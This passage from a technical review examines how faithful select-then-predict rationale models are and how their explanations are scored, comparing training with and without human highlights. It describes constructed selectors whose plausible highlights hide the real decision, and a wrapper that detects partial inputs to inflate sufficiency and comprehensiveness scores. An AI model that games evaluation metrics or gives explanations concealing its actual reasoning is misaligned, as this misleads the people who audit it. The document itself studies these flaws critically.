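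The select-then-predict design suggests that the selected text is a summary, since selection comes first. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the design guarantees neither reading when training exposes both networks to the classification task. The selector may predict the label before selecting text, which makes the actual sequence "predict-select-predict". They accept that a selector with no access to the task could produce true summaries, but in 2020 they knew of no such model.

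A pipeline selector trained only on human highlights still learns the task indirectly, even though it never receives a label during training. This is because people chose the film-review highlights to justify labels. The selector therefore also learns to pick out evidence for a label, although the architecture leads users to expect a summary. Highlights that people make for a question before anyone proposes an answer would suit the architecture better.

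### Selectors built to conceal a decision

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show by construction that a select-then-predict model can be as opaque as any other neural network. They start with an ordinary classifier that reads the full text and labels it positive or negative. Their selector then picks the first word of the text if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative. A predictor can learn to recover the label from the number of words it receives, an extreme form of label encoding. The finished model should be as accurate as the original classifier, but its highlights explain nothing about why the classifier chose the label.

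A selector that only picks opening words would be easy to notice, so the second version picks words that fit the classifier's answer. If the answer is "positive", it picks the three most positive words in the text, and if it is "negative", the three most negative. These highlights would look reasonable to a reader, but the label still comes from a classifier that nobody can inspect.

As a last step, Zheng and colleagues propose replacing the visible classifier and the word-picking rule with a new neural selector trained to imitate their combined behaviour. The resulting model has the standard architecture of one selector and one predictor, so its structure does not show that the selector makes the decision.

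Highlight supervision closely resembles this last step. An annotator who knows that a review is negative and marks the most damning phrases does much the same as the classifier and the rule together, and a selector trained on the marks learns to imitate the result. Unlike the annotator, who was given the correct label, the selector has to infer a label from the text.

The construction proves that such models are possible, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Zheng and colleagues argue that a flexible enough selector could learn the same behaviour on its own. They think the problem is that people don't understand how the selector chooses. People who did could spot the hidden classifier and reject the model.

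They also compare the highlight to the last internal layer of an image classifier, which condenses an image into features before a simple final step assigns the label. Researchers rarely accept those features as an explanation, because the network that produces them is opaque. The comparison somewhat understates the value of highlights, since a user can read the selected words and dispute them, and a developer can give the predictor other words to see what it does. But these checks examine only the predictor, so they don't answer the objection that the selector is opaque.

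### How predictable are the selections?

Zheng and colleagues also tested how two selectors, both trained without human highlights, respond to small changes in the text. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single-sentence film reviews with five labels from strongly negative to strongly positive. One selector used Lei and colleagues' 2016 method. The other used a later method that multiplies each word's representation by a weight between 0 and 1 and counts a word as selected if its weight is above zero.

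The test replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a word of similar meaning, such as "author" for "writer". BERT proposed 30 words that fitted the sentence, and the test used one only if a dictionary database also listed it as a synonym of the original word. Five graduate students checked 100 of the altered sentences. They judged that 91 had kept their sentiment, and that in all 91 the original highlight still supported the label.

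When a replacement left the predicted label unchanged, the highlight still changed in 22.6 per cent of cases for the 2016 method and 33.5 per cent for the weighted one. Most of these changes added or dropped a single word. The changes were spread across many sentences, so a few awkward sentences can't explain the result.

For the 2016 method, 78.3 per cent of the changes were at the replaced word itself, which suggests only that the selector treats near-synonyms differently. The figure for the weighted method was 29.6 per cent. The other changes affected unreplaced words, often five or more positions away. Some replacements also damaged the grammar ("Errol Morris have often dealt with"), which may explain part of the instability. Adjectives and adverbs, which express most of the sentiment, were relatively stable under both methods.

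In a small user study, graduate students with machine-learning knowledge saw ten examples of how a model's highlight changed, or didn't, after a replacement. For each of 20 new sentences, they then chose which of two options showed the model's real selections. They gave 45 correct answers out of 80, where guessing would average 40. The numbers are too small to prove that people can't learn to predict the selector. A true success rate of around 65 per cent is compatible with this result, and ten examples are not much to learn from. But these participants knew more about such models than most users do, and some reported "lots of guessing".

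A selector trained on human highlights might be easier to anticipate, because people have a fair idea of what other people would mark, but the closest evidence is discouraging. It concerns deliberate attacks rather than harmless synonyms. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, searched for short meaningless phrases that would change the highlight without changing the label. In one case, inserting "yet coincidentally first as given" into a beer review produced an obviously wrong highlight, though the label stayed correct. Zhang and colleagues report that training on human highlights made models' highlights easier to disturb in this way.

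### Predicting first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the decision explicit by predicting before selecting. In their "predict-select-verify" scheme, the predictor reads the full text and returns a label ŷ = m_p(x). A selector then searches for a highlight h that gives the same label when passed to the same predictor, so that m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ. The last step checks that the two labels match.

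The selector in this scheme cannot influence the label, because the label is predicted before anything is selected. The highlight is presented as evidence, so readers should not mistake it for a summary. The scheme also does not reduce accuracy, whereas select-then-predict models are often less accurate than models that read the full text. In the comparison that Jacovi and Goldberg compiled, the select-then-predict model FRESH did not increase the error on MultiRC but raised it by 90 per cent on a two-label version of SST.

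This design loses the original guarantee because the predictor now reads every word. Passing the check shows only that the highlighted words would have been enough for the same prediction. Suppose the full-text predictor calls the review about Iran negative because of "Iran", but would also return "negative" for "disappointed" alone. The highlight "disappointed" then passes the check, and the user still doesn't learn about "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge this limit and don't claim that the selector shows all the evidence the predictor considered. Training such a selector on human highlights would make the omission more likely, since many different highlights can pass the check and the training would favour the ones people find reasonable.

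To choose among highlights, they let the user ask a contrastive question: why this label and not another? The user picks the other label and a highlight that seems to support it. If the predictor outputs that label when given the highlight, a search finds the smallest addition to the highlight that restores the original prediction. In one of their examples, a model had classified a business story about a flaw in Siemens mobile phones as science and technology. Given the body of the article without its headline, the model predicted "business". Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline switched the prediction back.

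The same procedure could show that the word "Iran" affects the prediction. A user might highlight "Interesting movie about the history of" as support for a positive label and find that adding "Iran" makes the prediction negative. If adding "disappointed" also made it negative, the search could return either word.

Zheng and colleagues object that the procedure runs the predictor on sentences with some of the words masked. A network trained on complete sentences has not seen input like this, so its outputs may be arbitrary. If so, getting "negative" from "disappointed" alone may reveal little about the word's role in the full review. Jacovi and Goldberg had partly anticipated this objection. They used BERT, which learned language by filling in masked words, and they included texts with random highlights when training it for the task, so masked input is less unfamiliar to the predictor. But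 random highlights seldom look like the short, pointed ones that a selector would produce as evidence, so the training may not cover the most important cases.

Zheng and colleagues prefer to keep selection before prediction. They want the selector to be an "unbiased evidence collector" that highlights all the relevant information and leaves the decision to the predictor. To confirm that a selector does this, people would have to understand how it chooses, and Zheng and colleagues offer no method for that. Their objection about masked text also applies to any test that deletes words and records how the model's confidence changes.

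## What sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores measure

Most automatic tests of faithfulness delete words from a text and record how the model's output changes. The two best-known scores of this kind, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are usually defined as they were in ERASER. DeYoung and colleagues offered them as simple first proposals and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question. Researchers have since used the scores to rank both explanation methods and models.

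### The two formulas

Let c(·) be the probability that the model gives, on some input, to the label it predicted for the full text x. For a highlight with mask h,

sufficiency = c(x) − c(h ⊙ x)

comprehensiveness = c(x) − c((1 − h) ⊙ x).

The mask 1 − h swaps the ones and zeros, so it keeps only the unselected words. A faithful highlight should have a low sufficiency score, because the selected words alone preserve the model's confidence. It should also have a high comprehensiveness score, because removing those words lowers the model's confidence.

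Suppose an ordinary classifier labels the "extraordinarily horrendous" film review negative with confidence 0.90. Its confidence in "negative" is 0.88 given only those two words and 0.55 given everything else. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, both good scores. With only two labels, the classifier still predicts "negative" at 0.55, so comprehensiveness can be fairly good even when the label doesn't change.

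Both scores can be negative. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) includes a film-review snippet that a model rates as more positive when it receives only the words "the greatest family-oriented", because the other words lower the rating.

The sign convention also varies between papers. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, set negative differences to zero and subtract the result from 1, which turns a sufficiency of 0.02 into 0.98. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, reverse the order of subtraction in the original difference, which turns 0.02 into −0.02. Higher is better in both versions.

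The two scores can also rank a pair of highlights in opposite orders. For example, a second two-word highlight for the same review might yield a confidence of 0.75 on its own and leave 0.30 when removed. Its sufficiency of 0.15 is worse than the first highlight's 0.02, but its comprehensiveness of 0.60 is better than 0.35. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible and argue that neither score need be mistaken. "Faithful" can mean that the words are enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests, or that the prediction depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests. They argue that evaluators have to justify their choice of score by how people will use the explanation.

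A select-then-predict model comes with another claim, that no unselected word reached the predictor. The architecture secures this, and neither formula tests it.

### Averaging over several lengths

Many explanation methods give every token an importance score but don't specify how many tokens to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues first select the highest-scoring tokens, up to the average length of the human highlights in the dataset. Since any single cut-off is arbitrary, they also compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average each score across these cut-offs. This average is called the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC.

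Suppose that removing these shares of a review lowers the model's confidence by 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.48. These drops add up to 1.20. The formula divides the total by six because it also counts the starting point, where no words are removed, so the averaged comprehensiveness is 0.20.

These averages mean little without a baseline. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues report a sufficiency of 0.093 for LIME, compared with 0.330 for random rankings. LIME queries the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the answers. On e-SNLI, attention weights scored 0.583, which is worse than the 0.487 for random rankings. LIME did well on most of the datasets, though perhaps partly because it finds important words by altering the text in much the same way as the scores do. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) cites critics who suspect that such tests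 measure the similarity between methods rather than faithfulness.

Averaging scores over several highlight lengths suits a ranking of tokens better than a single mask. An evaluator could rank tokens by the selector's probabilities and score the top 1 per cent, the top 5 per cent and so on, but the predictor would never have received most of those highlights. For a select-then-predict model, the score at the length it selected is more informative.

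Some recent work prefers "soft" versions of the scores, which *Disagreeing Rationales* lists beside the originals. *Noiser* (2025) argues that deleting whole tokens treats them all as equally important, and instead masks part of each token's internal representation according to the token's importance. This objection is weaker for select-then-predict models, which do pass on some tokens whole and withhold the rest.

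### Scoring a select-then-predict model

DeYoung and colleagues did not score their own select-then-predict baselines for sufficiency or comprehensiveness. They considered these models "inherently faithful", provided that the selector and predictor are independent networks. Because the model has two parts, computing the scores requires first deciding what c(·) refers to. In the table, m_p and m are the predictor's and the full model's confidence in the original label.

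| What counts as the model | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pipeline, with the original mask kept | m_p(h ⊙ x) − m_p(h ⊙ x) = 0 | m_p(h ⊙ x) − m_p(blanks) |
| The predictor, given the full text | m_p(x) − m_p(h ⊙ x) | m_p(x) − m_p((1 − h) ⊙ x) |
| The whole pipeline, with the selector rerun | m(x) − m(h ⊙ x) | m(x) − m((1 − h) ⊙ x) |

If the evaluator keeps the original mask, sufficiency compares the predictor's output on the highlight with itself. The score is therefore zero unless the implementation differs in some detail, such as deleting words that training had replaced with blanks. A selector that picks words at random would get the same perfect score. Comprehensiveness does vary, but it measures only how much more confident the predictor is with the highlight than with no words.

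Giving the predictor the full text avoids this circularity but creates an input that the predictor never receives in use. Suppose a predictor trained on short highlights gives "negative" 0.90 for "extraordinarily horrendous" and 0.60 for the whole review. Sufficiency is −0.30, apparently an excellent score, but it may only show that the predictor performs poorly on long texts. A developer might want to know how the predictor would handle the words that the selector left out, but this test doesn't describe a prediction the model actually made.

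If the selector runs again on the reduced text, it can pick new words. With "extraordinarily horrendous" gone, it might pick "waste any more words", and the predictor might return "negative" with confidence 0.85. Comprehensiveness is then only 0.05, even though the original prediction came entirely from the two deleted words. The score therefore measures how much confidence in the label drops when the selector can choose other words.

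Rerunning the selector has the advantage that its behaviour then affects the result. For example, the selector described earlier passes on "disappointed" only when a review also mentions Iran. If the evaluator reduces the review to "disappointed", the mention of Iran is gone, so the selector does not pass on the word and the predictor's confidence may fall sharply. Poor sufficiency would then correctly show that the highlight was not enough for the decision. But the selector was trained on whole reviews and might fail on a one-word text for that reason alone.

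A separate classifier can also score the highlights. EVAL-X, for example, is an evaluator model meant to detect labels encoded in the choice of highlighted words. The scores then measure how informative the words are to that classifier, which may use them differently from the original predictor.

### How human highlights score

Carton and colleagues applied the two scores to human highlights in six datasets. Four came from ERASER (film reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI), and the other two were SST and WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. They trained four kinds of classifier on full texts: logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM (an older neural network) and RoBERTa (a stronger relative of BERT). They then deleted either the unmarked or the marked words and measured how much the classifier's confidence changed.

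The human highlights often scored poorly. RoBERTa was generally the most accurate classifier, but in five of the six datasets its confidence fell more than that of the simpler models when the input was reduced to the highlights. The average drop for RoBERTa was about 0.23 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on MultiRC. Its comprehensiveness scores ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.5, while the simplest models tended to score far lower.

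A poor score can result from a flaw in the highlight or in the classifier. In one FEVER example, the claim gives the release year of the album *No Way Out*, but the annotator's highlight left out the album's title. The classifier's confidence fell by 0.995 when it was given only the highlight. In an e-SNLI example, the first sentence describes a man sitting on a couch and the second describes him lying down. Carton and colleagues consider the highlight sufficient, but confidence fell by 0.998 because the classifier had not learned that these descriptions conflict.

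The classifier's default prediction also distorts the scores. WikiAttack's annotators marked only attacks, so a harmless comment usually has an empty highlight. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even when it receives no text. For one harmless comment with an empty highlight, removing all the text lowered RoBERTa's confidence by only 0.029, so the empty highlight scored as almost perfectly sufficient.

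To correct for this, Carton and colleagues measure the "null difference", the fall in confidence from the full text to an empty one. Normalised sufficiency is the share of this difference that the highlight alone preserves, and normalised comprehensiveness is the share lost when the highlight is removed. Higher is better for both. Suppose the classifier with confidences of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.55 gives "negative" 0.50 on an empty text. The null difference is then 0.40. The highlight alone preserves 0.38 of it, for a normalised sufficiency of 0.95, and removing the highlight loses 0.35 of it, for a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.88. If the classifier instead gave "negative" 0.86 on an empty text, the null difference would be 0.04, and the highlight would preserve only 0.02 of it. The same raw sufficiency of 0.02 would then become a mediocre normalised score of 0.50.

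After this correction, the highlights of harmless WikiAttack comments scored barely better than an empty text. In FEVER, most of the difference in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims disappeared, which shows that it came from the model's default. However, the correction can inflate scores when a model is unsure of its prediction. Logistic regression on SST often gave its predicted label a probability of only 0.5 to 0.7, which made the null difference small and the normalised scores very high.

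Carton and colleagues also checked how much of the apparent insufficiency of human highlights arose because classifiers had never seen such fragments in training. They compared RoBERTa's accuracy when it was trained and tested on full texts, trained on full texts and tested on highlights, and trained and tested on highlights. Training on highlights improved accuracy on highlights in four of the six datasets, significantly so for e-SNLI. Unfamiliar input therefore explained some of the apparent insufficiency.

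A drop in confidence did not reliably come with a drop in accuracy either. MultiRC and SST had almost the same sufficiency scores, but when a classifier trained on full texts received only the highlights, its accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on SST.

The scores still depend on the classifier in newer models. Kamp and colleagues scored human highlights in six datasets with four small language models, training each three times per task. BERT's average sufficiency was positive across the tasks, while the average for ModernBERT, a later model of similar design, was negative overall. The same highlights thus seem insufficient for one model and better than the full text for another. Kamp and colleagues propose calling the score "contextual impact" because it reflects how the unmarked words help or hurt the prediction as much as what the marked words contain.

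Kamp and colleagues found that models tended to do better on texts whose highlights were less sufficient, the opposite of what they had expected. On a cross-topic test of recognising arguments, a version of BERT trained to attend to the human highlights was right 62 percentage points more often on the tenth of texts with the worst sufficiency than on the tenth with the best. ModernBERT showed little or no gap. The pattern may partly result from how the score is calculated. Kamp and colleagues describe it in terms of the correct label's probability, and if a model gives that label a probability of 0.2 on the full text, the probability cannot fall by more than 0.2 when the model sees only the highlights. Texts that the model gets wrong will therefore tend to have small drops, which count as high sufficiency, whatever their highlights contain.

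### Redundant evidence and incomplete marking

A highlight gets a lower comprehensiveness score whenever the remaining text supports the same label. For example, a classifier might return "negative" if a review contains "horrendous" or "waste". For the film review, which contains both, the highlight "horrendous" has perfect sufficiency but a comprehensiveness of zero, because "waste" remains after the deletion. In a select-then-predict model, the predictor may have received only "horrendous", so the highlight shows exactly what it used. The score is still lower if the evaluator gives the predictor the remaining words, because they include "waste".

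Carton and colleagues tested how common such redundancy is by deleting random fractions of the tokens in each human highlight and recomputing both scores. If several phrases in a highlight each support the label, a shortened highlight should remain sufficient, while comprehensiveness should fall quickly because the remaining text now contains one of those phrases. They found this pattern in film reviews, SST and WikiAttack. In e-SNLI, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness slowly, which suggests that the highlighted words support the label only in combination.

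Incomplete marking lowers comprehensiveness scores, as redundancy does. Film-review annotators left much of the evidence unmarked, so a classifier can keep its prediction after everything they did mark is removed. A low score then results from the annotators' instructions and is not evidence that the marked words were unimportant to the classifier, or that a selector trained on them is unfaithful.

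It is hard to tell from a finished dataset whether the annotators highlighted all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues treat the highlights in FEVER and e-SNLI as more or less exhaustive. Carton and colleagues expected this of e-SNLI but not of FEVER. Wiegreffe and Marasović do not consider e-SNLI exhaustive, because its creators accepted some explanations that covered a single piece of evidence and allowed marks in only one of the two sentences for neutral pairs. The scores don't settle the question either, since film reviews had the second-highest comprehensiveness for RoBERTa although nobody had asked the annotators to mark all the evidence.

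Wiegreffe and Marasović advise dataset creators to publish the exact instructions they gave annotators, and advise others not to guess from a general description whether the highlights are complete. They regard sufficiency as necessary for a valid highlight, meaning that the marked words together must reasonably indicate the label. Some labels can't be highlighted this way, such as a label for the absence of an insult, because no particular words show it. Comprehensiveness isn't necessary for validity, but it makes faithfulness easier to measure. If developers require a model to select all the evidence, they should also collect exhaustive human highlights for comparison. Otherwise the model will select evidence that annotators weren't asked to mark, and will seem implausible as a result.

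A classifier's sufficiency score is a poor substitute for human judgement in applying this advice. The e-SNLI highlight about the man on the couch would fail such a screen because of a gap in what the classifier has learned. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, 2025) tried this kind of screening on 99,125 highlights, in which cancer-data specialists had marked the evidence for a cancer's primary site in pathology reports. Adding all the highlights in the training set as extra examples raised one model's macro-averaged F1 from 0.597 to 0.617. Keeping only those above a lenient sufficiency threshold gave 0.620, and a strict threshold gave 0.610. A second model gained more from screening, but it too did better with the lenient threshold. The experiment tested whether the highlights were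 useful for training, not whether they were faithful, but it gives little reason to trust sufficiency as a general measure of quality.

### Changing the score without changing the highlight

Hsia and colleagues raised both scores without changing a classifier's predictions or highlights on ordinary texts. Their method relies on the fact that a highlight, or a text with its highlight removed, doesn't look like a normal document. They trained a second network to recognise whether an input is a full text, a highlight alone or a text without its highlight, and which label it belongs to. Full texts go to the original classifier. For a highlight alone, the combined system returns the matching label with confidence 1, and for a text without its highlight it gives that label confidence 0.

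If the detector makes no errors, sufficiency and comprehensiveness reach the best values they can reach together. On film reviews, with attention-based highlights covering 10 per cent of the tokens, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 while the classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4. On BoolQ, comprehensiveness for a gradient-based method rose from 0.03 to 0.73.

| Average change over four highlighting methods | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (sign reversed, higher is better) |
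|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | +0.59 | +0.05 |
| BoolQ | +0.63 | +0.20 |

Sufficiency rose less on film reviews because the original classifier's average confidence on the highlights was already 85.8 per cent. Even random highlights, once wrapped, outscored every unwrapped method on the sum of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Hsia and colleagues report identical figures for random highlights on both datasets, which may be a copying error, but the other methods show the same large rise in comprehensiveness.

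Someone would have to build this wrapper deliberately, but a predictor trained only on highlights may learn to behave somewhat like it. Its training teaches it to make confident predictions from highlights and teaches it nothing about the remaining text. Good scores would then partly reflect the predictor's training data.

Edin and colleagues found that models can also score differently when their explanations are equally faithful. They compared two linear models with four inputs, both of which output 1 when all the inputs are present. The first weights its inputs 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. These weights are perfectly faithful explanations of the two models. Removing inputs one at a time, most important first, and averaging the resulting drops in output gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. Sufficiency also favours the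 second model, because it relies on fewer inputs.

On the same short reviews, the highest score that any ranking of the words could achieve averaged about 0.3 for one real language model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text. Rescaling hardly changed how explanation methods ranked within a model, but it often changed how the models ranked. Edin and colleagues count eleven published studies that compared unscaled scores across models, including the 2024 study by Resck and colleagues of classifiers trained on human highlights.

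### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison of selectors trained with and without human marks should use highlights of equal length, because longer highlights have an advantage on both scores. A highlight that covers the whole text has perfect sufficiency and about the highest comprehensiveness the model allows. Supervised selectors tend towards the annotators' usual highlight length, whereas an unsupervised selector's highlight length depends on the penalty its developers chose. In a hate-speech dataset, Kamp and colleagues found better sufficiency for the set of words that at least one annotator had marked than for the set that all annotators had marked. They attribute this to the value of disputed words, but the first set is also longer. Random highlights of the same length would show how much of a score comes from length alone.

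The scoring model also needs suitable training on partial inputs. Hsia and colleagues describe two existing remedies. One removes the important words from the training texts and trains a new classifier, but this is a different classifier from the one whose decisions needed explaining. The other adds randomly masked copies of the training texts from the start, so that a single model learns to handle both full and partial inputs. This should reduce accidental confusion from partial inputs, although it wouldn't stop a model from treating highlights specially. It also changes a select-then-predict model, whose predictor would otherwise learn only from the words its selector sends.

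Finally, the same model should score both sets of highlights, which is difficult when each selector has its own predictor. A common classifier makes the comparison fair, but its scores measure how informative the words are to that classifier. Measuring faithfulness to each select-then-predict model requires that model's own predictor. Scores from different predictors then need rescaling, which Edin and colleagues recommend even for models that differ only in their random seed. Their approximate rescaling method took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens.

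## Scores of extractors trained with and without human highlights

A researcher could measure how human highlights affect faithfulness by training the same select-then-predict model with and without them and changing nothing else. Published comparisons depart from this design. Some omit faithfulness scores, some change the selector as well as its training, and some use classifiers that read the whole text.

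### Overlap and accuracy in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues trained the 2016 method of Lei and colleagues both with and without human highlights. The method is a true select-then-predict model, and they reported only its classification scores and its agreement with the human highlights. The table also includes their BERT pipeline, which they trained only with human highlights. All scores run from 0 to 1.

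| Dataset | Classification, 2016 method, without → with highlights | Token F1, 2016 method, without → with highlights | Classification, pipeline | Token F1, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.461 → 0.461 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.708 | 0.468 |
| BoolQ | 0.380 → 0.381 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.134 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.920 → 0.914 | 0.322 → 0.285 | 0.860 | 0.145 |
| FEVER | 0.718 → 0.719 | 0.000 → 0.234 | 0.877 | 0.812 |
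| MultiRC | 0.648 → 0.655 | 0.000 → 0.456 | 0.633 | 0.412 |
| CoS-E | 0.476 → 0.477 | 0.000 → 0.331 | 0.344 | 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | 0.903 → 0.917 | 0.379 → 0.692 | 0.733 | 0.701 |

Supervision raised token F1 on four datasets and lowered it slightly on film reviews, but changed the classification score by no more than 0.014 on any of them. In the three rows from FEVER to CoS-E, a token F1 of zero means that practically none of the words people marked reached the unsupervised predictor. For MultiRC and CoS-E, DeYoung and colleagues attribute this to failed training. Yet the supervised predictor, which did receive some of the marked words, classified hardly any better. It may have made little use of them and relied instead on the claim or question, or on other words in the document. A comprehensiveness score could have helped show whether it did.

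DeYoung and colleagues computed faithfulness scores for ordinary classifiers, using three methods to rank the words: attention weights, gradients and LIME. They measured agreement with people by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when the words people marked rank above the unmarked ones. In five of the seven datasets, attention weights agreed best with the human marks but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three. On film reviews, for example, attention scored 0.417 for agreement and 0.129 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.280 and 0.187. The classifier was the same each time, so the difference must come from how the words were ranked.

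### FRESH and A2R with human highlights added

*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) reports faithfulness scores for select-then-predict models trained with and without human highlights. It uses five datasets and builds every model on BigBird, a language model that accepts texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Each score is an average over three random seeds and five highlight lengths, from 1 to 50 per cent of the tokens. All methods use the same lengths, so supervised highlights can't gain an advantage by being longer.

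Two of Chan and colleagues' baselines are select-then-predict models. One is a version of FRESH with no trained selector. Its predictor receives highlights from integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients of a classifier's output at several points between a blank input and the real text. The other, A2R, jointly trains a selector and two predictors, one of which uses the full input and helps guide the other. Chan and colleagues then added highlight supervision to both models to create FRESH+P and A2R+P.

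Each cell in the table gives the score without human highlights, then the score with them. The task score is accuracy for SST (here with two labels) and CoS-E, and macro-averaged F1 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Token F1 | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | FRESH | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.219 ± 0.057 → 0.175 ± 0.043 | 41.2 → 71.5 | 78.8 ± 6.5 → 79.0 ± 5.2 |
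| SST | A2R | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.283 ± 0.104 → 0.290 ± 0.016 | 46.7 → 71.0 | 79.4 ± 11.7 → 81.3 ± 0.5 |
| Movie Reviews | FRESH | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.234 ± 0.034 → 0.193 ± 0.062 | 48.3 → 89.5 | 94.0 ± 1.4 → 74.8 ± 12.2 |
| Movie Reviews | A2R | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.267 ± 0.050 → 0.267 ± 0.076 | 19.8 → 88.8 | 79.8 ± 7.1 → 73.2 ± 0.8 |
| CoS-E | FRESH | 0.000 → 0.013 | 0.037 ± 0.036 → 0.013 ± 0.021 | 39.4 → 69.8 | 24.8 ± 3.5 → 20.4 ± 0.7 |
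| CoS-E | A2R | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.014 ± 0.021 → 0.001 ± 0.001 | 33.1 → 67.6 | 21.8 ± 1.3 → 20.9 ± 0.5 |
| MultiRC | FRESH | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.176 ± 0.029 → 0.000 ± 0.013 | 48.0 → 77.9 | 64.5 ± 3.4 → 38.4 ± 5.3 |
| MultiRC | A2R | 0.000 → 0.000 | −0.010 ± 0.029 → 0.011 ± 0.024 | 45.5 → 76.2 | 36.4 ± 0.0 → 41.4 ± 8.7 |
| e-SNLI | FRESH | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.120 ± 0.075 → 0.143 ± 0.072 | 53.7 → 77.6 | 72.9 ± 8.7 → 73.4 ± 12.9 |
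| e-SNLI | A2R | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.053 ± 0.048 → 0.182 ± 0.097 | 29.5 → 77.3 | 52.7 ± 14.1 → 77.3 ± 0.7 |

Training on human highlights raised token F1 in every row, by 24 to 69 points. The sufficiency column is uninformative because the score is zero by design when the predictor receives only the highlight. The only nonzero score, 0.013 for FRESH+P on CoS-E, has the same value and spread as that model's comprehensiveness score, so it may be a copying error.

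With human highlights, average comprehensiveness over the five datasets fell from 0.157 to 0.105 for FRESH and rose from 0.121 to 0.150 for A2R. Much of this change comes from models that failed to learn the task. On CoS-E, all four versions scored close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five answers. On MultiRC, A2R without human highlights got exactly the same F1 with every seed, which suggests that it gave every text the same label. A predictor that ignores its input has a comprehensiveness of zero whatever the highlight contains. The largest fall in the table, from 0.176 to 0.000 for FRESH on MultiRC, came with a drop in F1 to 38.4, so it was probably caused by a failed predictor rather than a less faithful selector.

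On the remaining datasets, SST, film reviews and e-SNLI, most of the changes are smaller than the variation between seeds. The only large change is A2R's gain on e-SNLI, where the model also seems to have learned the task much better. However, its F1 with human highlights is identical to its token F1 and may be another copying error. These results don't show that highlight supervision makes a select-then-predict model either more or less faithful.

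The accuracy losses should also be interpreted cautiously. FRESH+P lost 19 points on film reviews and 26 on MultiRC, but DeYoung and colleagues' pipeline, which also trained on human highlights, scored 0.860 and 0.633 on the same datasets. The losses are therefore more likely to come from the implementation of FRESH+P than from the highlights. FRESH+P also differs from FRESH in more than its supervision, because it replaces gradients with a trained selector. A2R provides a better comparison because both versions have a trained selector.

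In a small user study, Chan and colleagues gave five annotators the highlights for 50 SST sentences and asked them to guess each model's prediction. The annotators guessed correctly 41.2 per cent of the time with A2R+P, compared with 83.6 per cent for the best of the other trained systems. A2R+P highlighted much the same words as people did but often predicted the wrong label. For example, it labelled "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description" positive, and all five annotators gave the match between highlight and prediction the lowest possible rating.

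The 41.2 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with A2R+P's test accuracy of 81.3 per cent. Readers who inferred the correct label from sensible highlights should have matched the model's prediction much more often, so the model in the study probably made unusually many mistakes on these 50 sentences. Annotators also agreed little with one another, with a κ of 0.25 for the guesses and 0.16 for the ratings.

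### The same highlights beside an ordinary classifier

FRESH+P has the same reported overlap scores as DLM-P, another system in the study, on all five datasets, so the two apparently use the same extractor. In DLM-P, however, the extractor works beside an ordinary classifier that reads the full text and never receives the highlights, so DLM-P is not a select-then-predict model. Its extractor learns to predict which words people would mark, but nothing in training connects those words to the classifier's decision.

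The comparison therefore holds the highlights fixed and changes how the classifier uses them. On SST, FRESH+P had an accuracy of 79.0 per cent and a sufficiency of 0.000, while DLM-P had 94.9 per cent and 0.255. On e-SNLI, FRESH+P had an F1 of 73.4 and a sufficiency of 0.000, while DLM-P had 90.8 and 0.371. A sufficiency of 0.000 is a perfect score, so the same highlights were far less sufficient for DLM-P than for FRESH+P.

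Chan and colleagues also trained classifiers to depend more on the extractor's highlights. The table pairs both these and the ordinary classifiers with highlights from human-trained extractors and from gradients, giving four combinations. Each cell shows comprehensiveness, then sufficiency. All four classifiers read the full text.

| Dataset | Gradients, ordinary classifier | Human-trained, ordinary classifier (DLM-P) | Gradients, classifier trained to fit (AA-F) | Human-trained, classifier trained to fit (DLM-FP) |
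|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.119 / 0.258 | 0.142 / 0.255 | 0.292 / 0.171 | 0.319 / 0.167 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.134 / 0.219 | 0.024 / 0.238 | 0.505 / 0.122 | 0.283 / 0.216 |
| CoS-E | 0.216 / 0.378 | 0.180 / 0.390 | 0.297 / 0.286 | 0.293 / 0.321 |
| MultiRC | 0.162 / 0.222 | 0.127 / 0.322 | 0.505 / −0.071 | 0.135 / 0.165 |
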